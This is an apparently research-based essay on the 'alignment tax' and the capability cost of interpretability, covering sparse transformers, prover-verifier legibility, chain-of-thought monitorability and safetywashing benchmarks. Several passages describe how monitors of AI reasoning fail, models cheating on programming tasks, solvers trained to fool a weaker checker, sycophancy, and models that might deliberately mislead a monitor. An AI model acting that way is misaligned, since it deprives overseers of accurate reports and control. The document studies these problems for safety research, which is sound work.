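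The other part arises because a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated features overlap. If their directions are random, the expected overlap is about

number of unrelated skills / number of dimensions

With 100 unrelated skills, the second part adds 0.1 to the tax rate in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 10,000. If the permanent part is 0.2, the total falls from 0.30 to 0.21. But the second part doesn't shrink if the number of skills grows as fast as the number of dimensions.

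Young proposes testing this by measuring the tax for each skill in models of different sizes. If the tax shrinks towards zero as models grow, it would come from limited space, while a tax that levels off would suggest a permanent overlap. He reports no experiment. Bai and colleagues found that small models lost points after RLHF and large ones didn't. This is consistent with Young's prediction, but their training data suited the large models better.

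*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* includes a rough comparison of this kind for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows how many IFEval points each model lost after safety training without OGPSA.

| Model size | After training on demonstrations | After training on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 3 billion | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 7 billion | 7.0 | 1.1 |

With preference training, the loss fell as the models got larger, as Young would expect if the loss came from limited space. With training on demonstrations, the largest model lost the most. Results from three models in one family aren't enough to establish the cause, and a loss on a test doesn't directly measure Young's tax rate. But the two columns suggest that the training method can matter as much as model size.

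### Could part of the tax be permanent?

The success of OGPSA and NSPO rules out the most extreme form of the conflict explanation, in which every gain in safety reduces some general capability. NSPO made Qwen much safer with almost no loss on seven general tests. Young's theory allows for such results, and he interprets NSPO as a way to get the part of the safety gain that doesn't reduce general capability. He also admits that NSPO's success is not evidence for his theory in particular, because any theory in which only some safety gains conflict with capability could explain it. His theory also doesn't fit every detail of the results. Young says that NSPO's larger losses were in mathematics and programming, but the largest was in instruction-following.

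The models that kept more of their skills under NSPO were less safe. But a better method might have improved both skills and safety, so the remaining trade-offs don't prove that part of the tax is permanent.

Another difficulty is that OGPSA and NSPO restrict changes to a model's weights, while Young's angles describe its internal representations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows that the difference can matter. The paper examines models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow bad task, and identifies a set of directions linked to that behaviour. Blocking those directions in the weight updates barely changed the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it. Blocking them in the representations prevented the broad misalignment. The two experiments trained different parts of the network, so the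 comparison is imperfect. Still, we can't infer Young's angle from the success of a projection on weights.

The evidence for projection also comes from a narrow range of models. The OGPSA team tested models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and Niu and colleagues tested models with 7 and 8 billion. Both teams started with assistants that had already been through post-training, so they measured the performance lost to extra safety training, not to alignment as a whole. Both took their safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each method's published scores come from the team that invented it, and nobody seems to have replicated either result independently.

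The general tests used for OGPSA and NSPO also leave out the skills that Young considers most likely to be permanently weakened by alignment. They mostly cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and instruction-following. A better test would ask a model for both legitimate help with advanced chemistry and help with making dangerous compounds. Researchers could train the model with several methods and compare how much legitimate help each version gives at the same level of safety. If the best methods preserved legitimate help, that would support the forgetting explanation. If every method reduced it by a similar amount, even in larger models, a permanent conflict between safety and legitimate help would become more likely.

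## Does making a language model readable make it less capable?

Making a language model readable has usually required more computing power, reduced capability, or both, but how much depends on what people want to read. OpenAI researchers built small models whose internal workings people can partly follow, and these needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. A model trained to write mathematical solutions that a weaker model could check was about 20 percentage points less accurate than one trained only to be correct. A later team avoided almost all of that loss by having a second model rewrite the solutions. A readable chain of thought has involved a smaller trade-off, because reasoning models already write one to improve their answers.

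Interpretable models did well on tables with meaningful columns, but none of them can write an essay or a computer program. Language models can, but they are black boxes, and the practical question is how much capability they lose when developers make parts of them easier to follow.

### Neurons that respond to several things

A language model's layers contain neurons, units that each produce a number in response to the text. If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, such as phrases about music, a person could start to read the model by listing what each neuron responds to. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. For example, researchers found a neuron in an image network that responds to cats' heads, paws and the fronts of cars.

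A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Sharing causes little confusion between features that rarely occur together. If the hypothesis is right, a network that gave each feature its own neuron would represent fewer features and perform worse. Young's theory attributes part of the alignment tax to the same kind of crowding.

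Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage sharing by changing one step in Anthropic's language models. The new step, called SoLU, takes the values x of a layer's neurons and calculates

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest numbers get most of the total. With four neurons, the approximate results are:

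| Values before | Values after |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

A feature that uses one strongly active neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its strength. Training therefore favors giving important features their own neurons.

On its own, this change made the models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. Elhage and colleagues then added LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales a layer's values. With it, the new models performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger, at every size up to 50 billion parameters. Training slowed by less than 1%.

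To test readability, some of the researchers spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at passages that activated it strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without it. The researchers examined 60 neurons from each model, so the difference in the 64-layer model is about five neurons and could easily be due to chance.

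Elhage and colleagues suspected that LayerNorm restored performance partly by undoing the effect of SoLU. SoLU weakens a feature that is spread over many neurons, but LayerNorm can strengthen it again before the next layer uses it. Some features may therefore have become harder to find, because they survive only in weak activity. They still considered SoLU a net gain, since they could understand more neurons than before. They later became more pessimistic about their test, which covered only strong responses and so could miss a neuron's other meanings.

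The experiment therefore doesn't show that neurons can be made more readable without reducing performance. SoLU alone made neurons more readable but reduced performance, and in the version that kept its performance, many features may still have shared neurons. Elhage and colleagues wanted a method that added almost no cost because they doubted that companies would pay millions of dollars more to train a model that was more readable but no more capable.

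### Removing most of the connections

SoLU leaves each neuron connected to many others, so a person who understands one neuron still has much of the network left to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of the connections. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. Each of its weights sets the strength of one connection, and a weight of zero means there is no connection.

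Researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They measured interpretability by the size of a model's circuits. A circuit is the smallest part of the model they could find that still does a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, some Python text opens with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. They then measured each model as follows:

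1. For each task, an algorithm removes as many units as it can, fixing each removed unit at its average value.
2. It keeps enough units to hold the model's error on the task at a set level.
3. The researchers count the connections between the units that remain.
4. They average the counts over the 20 tasks. A lower average means a more interpretable model.

A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted Python code about equally well. The sparse model's circuit for quotation marks had 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the point where the quotation has to close.

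A readable circuit can help people predict a model's mistakes. In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The researchers found that the model averages the evidence of open brackets over the whole text. They predicted that the model would fail on very long lists, which dilute the average, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. A developer who knows about such a fault can look for a remedy, a benefit that the model's average score does not measure.

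When the total number of weights, including zeros, stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and easier to interpret but the model less capable. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both capability and interpretability, because there are more places to put the connections and each neuron has fewer of them. Larger models therefore had a better Pareto frontier.

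Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. If the price rises in proportion, the sparse equivalent of a model that costs $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion. A company might be able to build a sparse model that matches a small dense one, but it could not afford the sparse equivalent of its best model, so using a sparse model would mean accepting lower capability.

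Gao and colleagues expect better training methods and software designed for sparse networks to make these models somewhat more efficient. They still think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and that training one to match the most advanced models is infeasible. They found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They also think capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, extra computing power would not be enough to make those models readable.

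Circuit size is only a rough measure of whether a person can understand a model. The researchers explained three simple-looking circuits by hand, which took about a day each. In more complex tasks, a concept was often still spread over several units that also did other work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked at single weights instead of circuits and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had explanations of their own, far more than in dense models. This is some further evidence that sparse models are more readable, but it doesn't reduce the loss of capability.

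Gao and colleagues suggest a less compute-intensive use for sparse models: helping researchers understand dense ones. They took a dense model that was already trained, then trained a sparse model along with "bridges", simple functions that translate between the two models' internal values. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one.

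The dense model keeps its full capability under this arrangement, and the only extra work for the developer is building the sparse companion. But Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations applies here too, since the companion may not match the dense model in every case. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. They propose saving computing power by training companions only on narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as refusals.

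### Models with named concepts

Developers can also build a model that first scores a text on concepts people have named in advance, such as legal language or a negative opinion, and then uses those scores to make its prediction. A user can read the scores and see how changing one affects the prediction.

The list limits what information the model can use. Suppose the next line of a recipe depends on whether the dough has risen, and no concept on the list covers this. A model that relies only on the list has to predict the line without that information. In Dziugaite and colleagues' terms, the restriction has raised the model's approximation error. A longer list would reduce this error but make the model harder for people to follow.

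Developers can instead add a channel for unnamed information. This may restore the model's performance, but users then can't read everything that affects the prediction. As with SoLU and LayerNorm, the features that make up for the lost performance may be the ones people can't see. A useful evaluation would therefore test the model with the unnamed channel switched on and off.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

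People don't always need to know how a model works to check its answers, just as a teacher can check a proof without knowing how the student found it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of readability, called legibility. A solution is legible if people can tell whether it is correct.

The researchers, then at OpenAI, first trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged the trained model's solutions more slowly and less accurately than those from before the training.

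The researchers then trained a solver together with a much weaker checker. In the main experiment, the checker had used a thousandth as much computing power in pretraining as the solver. Training went through several rounds, each with two stages:

1. The checker learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The solver learns to write correct solutions that get high scores. It also practises writing incorrect solutions that get high scores, which provide harder examples for the checker in the next round.

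When the solver is trying to be correct, its reward depends on s, the checker's score minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

| Checker's score | Reward if correct | Reward if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | s | −s |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution with a score just below average therefore earns −1, while an incorrect one with s = 0.5 earns −0.5. The researchers prioritized a high checker score over correctness because training went worse when they did the reverse. This choice may explain part of the solver's loss in accuracy.

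By the end of training, contractors could judge the solver's work about as well as solutions from before training, and the solver had become much more accurate. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at 60% for the solver and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

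The result depends on the checker. When the checker had only a ten-thousandth of the solver's computing power, training became unstable and produced a weak solver with poor legibility. When the two models were the same size, the solver was accurate but its solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues did not rule out that better settings would have fixed either problem.

They also warn that they may have overestimated the tax. The solver had to work out its answer in the same text it presented, with no chance to revise it. The comparison model might have been more legible, though less accurate, if they had stopped its training earlier. They used only one set of problems, which were fairly easy and had standard solutions.

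### Adding a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem and another could write up the solution. Kim and Lee tested this idea. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker checker could assess them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer. The solver and translator were both versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the checker was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion.

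| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before this training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

On the 1,024 test problems, the difference between 57.0% and 56.9% is one answer. The translator therefore removed almost all of the accuracy loss, but the developer has to train a second model and run it for every solution.

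The last row probably exaggerates the benefit of a translator. The single model wrote its proof without first working through the problem in a chain of thought, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low score. Their experiment shows that translation preserved accuracy, but they did not test whether it made the solutions easier for people to check. They report only that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured.

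The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator is supposed to keep those wrong answers too. A user therefore depends on the checker to give the wrong solutions low scores. The accuracy figures don't measure how often the checker does this.

A translated solution may not describe how the solver found its answer. This is acceptable in mathematics, because a valid proof supports its conclusion however someone discovered it. But if a bank wants to know whether an applicant's address influenced a model's recommendation to refuse a loan, it needs evidence about the reasoning the model actually used. A well-written argument for refusal would not provide that evidence.

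### Paying for a more informative chain of thought

A chain of thought can provide some of that evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model relied on a hint. The monitor is often another language model. The chain of thought doesn't have to include every step. For example, a model that multiplies two long numbers can leave out 2 × 2 = 4 because the monitor can fill in that step.

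OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds. In the first, researchers change the question, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor looks for signs that the change affected the answer. In the second, they use problems with few possible solutions, and the monitor identifies which steps the model took. In the third, the monitor predicts something that researchers can measure in the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task. The score is

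monitorability = share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

If a monitor detects 90% of the cases in which a model used a hint and correctly reports no hint use in 80% of the others, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that reported hint use every time would score zero, because it would be wrong in every case where the model didn't use a hint.

OpenAI then trained a family of models, using about 100 times as much computing power to pretrain the largest as the smallest. It trained them all further on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, and tested each with different amounts of reasoning. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and the small model's chain of thought was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a large model does more calculation for each word it writes, so it can do more of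 its reasoning without writing it down.

OpenAI calls the cost of this substitution the monitorability tax, and measures it in two ways. These invented figures show the difference:

| Option | Computing power per answer | Correct answers | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 1 unit | 70% | 0.50 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 4 units | 70% | 0.70 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 4 units | 73% | 0.60 |

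A company that switches from the large model with brief reasoning to the small one keeps the same accuracy but uses three more units of computing power. If it was willing to use four units anyway, it could have reached 73% with the large model, so the tax is 3 percentage points of accuracy. In OpenAI's experiments, a small loss of capability came with a much larger gain in monitorability.

The evidence has some gaps. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model did not fit the trend. The capability tests closely resembled the training tasks, so the loss of capability could be different on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison also leaves out the extra time users wait for a longer answer.

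Capability and monitorability can improve together. Longer reasoning tends to make a model's chain of thought easier to monitor, and it often improves the model's answers too. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early on and did not fall much afterward. Developers can also ask a model follow-up questions about its answer and monitor the new reasoning. This takes extra computing power, but only for the answers they want to examine.

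Keeping a model readable may also mean avoiding training that would make it more capable. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI aims not to put strong direct training pressure on the chain of thought, because this could make it less informative. OpenAI's comparison of small and large models does not measure how much capability, if any, is lost by avoiding such training.

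### Does monitorability depend on capability?

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that monitorability does not always fall as models become more capable. If it did, developers would face a steadily growing alignment tax. They trained two small reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, science and instruction-following. They rewarded the models for correct answers and proper formatting, not for an informative chain of thought, and measured capability and monitorability throughout training.

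Monitorability and capability were only weakly related, and the relationship varied by case. In mathematics, the smaller model became easier to monitor as it became more capable, while the larger model showed the opposite pattern. In programming, the larger model improved on both. Xiong and colleagues call monitorability "orthogonal to capability", but that overstates the results, which include both positive and negative links.

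The training data made a clear difference. The table shows the highest average monitorability that each model reached:

| Training data | 4-billion model | 1.5-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except instruction-following | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| Instruction-following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| Everything together | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Everything else first, then instruction-following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

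Models trained on instruction-following last scored best, but some of their advantage could come from extra training, since they had 1,200 training steps and the others had 800. Most of the gains in monitorability came in the first 300 steps. After that, monitorability changed little in several cases, and it fell slightly when models trained only on mathematics.

A weak correlation doesn't prove that models can be made monitorable without losing capability, because these models may have started well inside the Pareto frontier, where both can improve at once. To find out whether the best monitorable model is less capable, researchers would have to compare models close to the frontier. Xiong and colleagues found that allowing longer reasoning during training sometimes gave better performance but smaller gains in monitorability, which is one sign of a trade-off. OpenAI's more favourable result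 for long reasoning came from changing how much an already trained model reasoned.

### Problems with the measure

All these comparisons depend on how well researchers can measure monitorability. In tests with hints, Guan and colleagues ask a model the same question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. The effect of the hint is

effect = share of hinted answers with the hint − share without it

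Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 11 times with the hint and 9 times without it. The effect appears to be about 7 percentage points, but a difference of two answers could easily be chance. OpenAI's original method kept every question with an effect above zero, and a hint that does nothing will show a positive effect about half the time by chance. The monitor's score then drops because it failed to detect an influence that didn't exist.

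Guan and colleagues corrected this by using 60% of the answers to decide whether the hint had a clear effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. An earlier test had seemed to show monitorability falling late in a training run. With the new method, too few questions from that stage qualified for a reliable score, so the test was not good evidence that monitorability fell. OpenAI had published its estimate of the monitorability tax before this correction.

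Even with the correction, two models can end up with scores based on different questions, because a hint that changes one model's answers may have no effect on another's. A gap between a small model's score and a large one's may therefore partly reflect which questions qualified. A model that mentions a hint may also be less likely to disclose something harmful, so a high score on these tests is limited evidence that a monitor would catch serious misbehaviour.

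In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a measure that doesn't require hints. A language model rates whether a person could follow the chain of thought, and whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. The researchers found that several leading models received high ratings on difficult tests. Because the measure works on existing chains of thought, a developer could test a model on the same questions before and after a change in training, and compare any fall in the ratings with the gain in capability. But a clear and complete argument may differ from the process that produced the answer. The researchers recommend separate tests for models that might deliberately mislead a monitor.

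## Are the two claims one claim?

The two claims have the same logical form but concern different requirements. Each compares the best system that meets a requirement with the best system that doesn't have to, and in both debates people have mistaken a lack of effort for a limit on what is possible. But interpretability concerns a model's form and alignment concerns its behaviour, so a model can meet either requirement without the other. Evidence that readable models predict well is therefore of little use in judging whether safe models are capable.

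### What the claims share

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, uses one formula for two trade-offs, accuracy against interpretability and accuracy against fairness. Like Dziugaite and colleagues, Fazelpour treats each requirement as a limit on which models an analyst may choose. The paper doesn't discuss the alignment tax, but the formula works for any requirement. A developer who insists that a language model refuse to help with malware also chooses from a smaller set, so

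best score among permitted systems ≤ best score among all systems

Read strictly, this rules out an alignment bonus, because an aligned system is itself one of "all systems". Experiments find bonuses because researchers compare the aligned model with a particular model that isn't the best possible. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* raised this objection about RLHF. The commenter expected that telling raters to reward only helpful replies and ignore harmlessness would not reduce capability and might increase it, so the lowest possible tax would be zero. The post's writers answered elsewhere in the discussion that some alignment techniques might still be the most cost-effective way to gain certain capabilities.

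Similarly, a readable model beats a black box only because the analyst trained a less accurate black box than was possible. If a four-line score beats 500 decision trees on a small dataset, a programmer could rewrite the four lines in a form nobody can follow, and the result would be a black box as accurate as the score.

In both debates, the resources reading can also be true while the necessity reading is false. The bank's points score became as accurate as the trees after 28 more days of work. Kim and Lee preserved almost all of a solver's accuracy by training and running a second model as a translator.

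Belief in either trade-off can also discourage the work that might disprove it. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes a suggestion by Rudin and a co-author that an interpretable model may always be possible and "we just have not been trying". Rudin was still calling the trade-off unnecessary and often wrong in an April 2026 keynote, according to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026).

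Researchers who expect safety to reduce capability might similarly avoid looking for methods that improve both. *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 65% disagreed that alignment research and advancing capabilities are mutually exclusive goals, and about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. Respondents overestimated their colleagues' hostility to such work, which could itself have discouraged some people from doing it.

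The effect is probably weaker for alignment than for interpretability. The post notes that all the leading AI companies adopted RLHF to some degree, and suggests they did so because it made their models more competitive. A company that wants a better chatbot has reason to look for training that improves both behaviour and usefulness, even if it cares little about safety. A bank that already has an accurate black-box model has less reason to look for a readable replacement, unless a regulator or its own staff ask for one.

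The history of image recognition also links the two debates. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* traces the alignment tax back to adversarial training, in which researchers train an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it. This training made classifiers more robust but less accurate. The classifiers lost predictive accuracy, as in the interpretability debate, to meet a requirement about behaviour, as in the alignment debate.

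### Form and behaviour

Suppose the bank adds a line to its points score that gives two points to anyone from a certain neighbourhood. Everyone can read the line, but the bank may now refuse reliable borrowers because of where they live. Being able to read the score makes the unfairness easier to find but doesn't prevent it. Conversely, a developer could train a language model that reliably refuses to help with malware even though nobody understands how it recognises such requests.

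The performance lost by making a model readable can be part of the alignment tax, but only for developers who think they must read a model to find out whether it is aligned. Yudkowsky counted this need for readability among the burdens of a careful project, which could not use a large neural network in many trusted parts of its system. Suppose that readable components lower a system's score by 5 points and training for good behaviour lowers it by 2. The alignment tax is then 7 points for a developer who trusts only readable components, but 2 points for one who is satisfied with tests of behaviour.

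### Means and ends

Fazelpour notes that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as trust, safety, better decisions or public accountability. If another method achieves the same purpose, they have no reason to accept a less accurate model just because it is readable. Users more often want good behaviour for its own sake. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 because it did what customers asked, so alignment can raise measured quality directly. Making a loan model readable doesn't in itself make its forecasts more accurate. Interpretability usually raises quality indirectly, by helping someone find a mistake.

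This difference is smaller for refusals. Someone who asks for working malware doesn't want the model to refuse, and the refusal benefits the people the malware would have harmed. Refusing would lower the model's score on a test of user satisfaction.

Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that two goals form a genuine trade-off only if it is impossible to satisfy both at once and the choice between them is hard, with each option better in some relevant respects. They think the choice between accuracy and interpretability often fails one of these conditions once people specify where and why they will use a model. Either some model satisfies both goals, or one option is clearly better for acquiring true beliefs. For example, a biologist who wants to learn which genes affect a disease gains little from an accurate forecast that she cannot interpret.

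Disputes about the alignment tax would be harder to settle in this way. A developer who knows what a chatbot is for still doesn't know how many harmless chemistry questions it may refuse in order to block one dangerous answer. Refusals burden some people and protect others, so the developer has to make a moral judgement about whose interests matter more.

### Trends with scale

The alignment tax may also shrink as models grow, while the accuracy–interpretability trade-off persists. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, RLHF lowered the scores of small models but raised or preserved those of large ones. Weight-sparse models have circuits that people can partly read, but they need so much computing power that Gao and colleagues thought it infeasible to build one that matches the most advanced models.

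The comparison is loose, though. Larger sparse models offered a better combination of capability and readability than smaller ones, and a readable chain of thought has required far smaller sacrifices than readable internals. The trend for alignment also depends on how researchers calculate it.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) calls the alignment tax a design choice and says that wider models reduce or eliminate it. A model's width is the number of values it uses to represent each piece of text at each layer. In five families of models, benchmark scores that had seemed to move in opposite directions moved together once the researchers divided them by width. In the Pythia family, the correlation changed from −0.989 to +0.963. The paper's explanation is that narrow models have to fit too many skills into too little space, which resembles the part of Young's theory about limited space.

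However, dividing two scores by the same number can create a correlation where none existed. Suppose a narrow model scores 50 on one test and 40 on another, and a model ten times as wide scores 70 and 30. If we divide the wide model's scores by 10, they become 7 and 3, so both appear to fall even though one skill improved and the other got worse. The change of sign is therefore weak evidence that width removes a conflict.

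### When a lower score is not a worse outcome

Even a real loss in a model's score may not harm the people the model is meant to serve. Fazelpour criticises the common assumption that a formal trade-off between two properties of a model reveals an unavoidable conflict between two social values.

An accuracy score may measure the wrong thing. In a well-known case in American health care, developers used spending on a patient as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed, and this was an especially poor measure for Black patients. A model that predicted spending less accurately could have been fairer and better at finding the sickest people. Fazelpour recommends checking the data when accuracy and fairness appear to conflict, before deciding how much of one to give up for the other.

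Measures of interpretability can fail in the same way. Fazelpour cites a study in which people lost trust in predictions after learning that a simple decision tree had made them. A hospital that gave up accuracy for such a tree to win its doctors' trust could lose their trust as well.

A model's score also doesn't measure how people use its predictions. Many models inform an expert who makes the final decision, and a less accurate model can help more if its mistakes differ from the expert's. Suppose a loan officer is good at judging small businesses and poor at judging students. A model that is accurate about students and mediocre about businesses may help her more than one with higher average accuracy that shares her weakness.

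An updated model may be right more often overall but wrong in cases where users had learned to rely on it. Developers sometimes accept a less accurate update to keep the model consistent with what users expect. Fazelpour counts this consistency as a gain in interpretability, in a broad sense, and says it can improve the joint performance of people and model over time.

Fazelpour doesn't claim that all conflicts disappear. For example, letting more people contest a decision can improve it but also delay it.

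Much of this reasoning applies to alignment. Some of the points InstructGPT lost on DROP probably reflected only the format of its answers, which was no loss to customers who like full sentences. But an aligned model can produce this kind of gain by itself, by answering more usefully, whereas a readable model needs a person to read it.

### The medical dispute

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medical AI should put accuracy before explainability. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Careful testing showed that such treatments help, while plausible theories have sometimes led doctors to harm their patients. A less accurate model misses diagnoses that a more accurate one would catch. London wrote that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal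 prejudice" unless there is evidence of some benefit that makes up for this.

London also drew a different lesson from the pneumonia records. A model that gives patients with asthma a low risk of death is correct about what happens under standard care, which includes sending them to intensive care. It becomes dangerous when it is used to predict who would die without that care. London proposes testing a system for one specific use and permitting only that use. Caruana and colleagues would reply that they found the problem by reading a model. A hospital that doesn't know about the asthma pattern may not realise that it is using the model for the wrong purpose.

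Hatherley and colleagues reply that accuracy is only one step towards better health. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, especially when the algorithm seems opaque to them. Some also use algorithms for purposes where accuracy matters less. In one study, a pathologist said that a system that only points out suspicious areas of an image "doesn't have to be very accurate", since the pathologist will examine them anyway. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a less accurate but interpretable system may sometimes give patients better outcomes, and that always preferring the more accurate black box could be a lethal prejudice too.

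To illustrate the dispute, suppose 100 patients have a disease that doctors would otherwise miss. A black box flags 90 of them and a readable model flags 85.

| Share of warnings that doctors act on | Patients treated with the black box | Patients treated with the readable model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for the black box, 85% for the readable model | 63 | 72 |
| 90% for both | 81 | 77 |

The readable model helps more patients only if doctors act on the black box's warnings at least 6% less often than on the readable model's. This calculation leaves out false alarms, and counting them could favour either system. Fazelpour cites research in which some post hoc explanations made experts rely more on an AI system and check it less carefully, which worsened their decisions.

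Hatherley and colleagues support their reply mainly with studies of how people respond to algorithms, rather than a trial comparing patients' health under the two kinds of system. They also acknowledge a study in which citizens' juries were less inclined to favour interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other fields. Patients and doctors may therefore want different things from these systems.

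The two sides are closer than their language suggests. London objects to a blanket preference for simple models, while Hatherley and colleagues object to a blanket preference for accurate ones. London also wants trials to measure a system's effect on patients' health before hospitals adopt it. Fazelpour accepts London's view that accurate decisions matter a great deal in medicine, but points out that a less accurate model can lead to more accurate decisions. A trial could show whether that happens with a particular system.

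### Safety tests that measure capability

An alignment tax is easiest to define when safety and capability are separate quantities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether they are separate in practice. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models (about 71%). They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on each of many safety benchmarks.

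On every benchmark in the table, a higher score means a safer model, so a positive correlation means that more capable models did better on safety.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
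| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues argue that a safety benchmark that correlates with capability about as strongly isn't clearly distinct from it, and ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are all above that figure. They found this problem in around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. A company could do this on these benchmarks just by training a larger model.

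Small differences in a measure can change the result. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, to judge whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is 60% confident in its answers and right 60% of the time, and another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09 when each answer is counted as right or wrong, where lower is better. The difference comes entirely from accuracy. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

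These results undermine the idea of a single alignment tax. Researchers who measure alignment with MT-Bench will tend to find that it improves with capability, partly because MT-Bench and capability tests measure much the same thing, but those who measure sycophancy may find a conflict between alignment and capability. An alignment bonus is therefore informative only if the alignment test measures something a more capable model wouldn't do better anyway.

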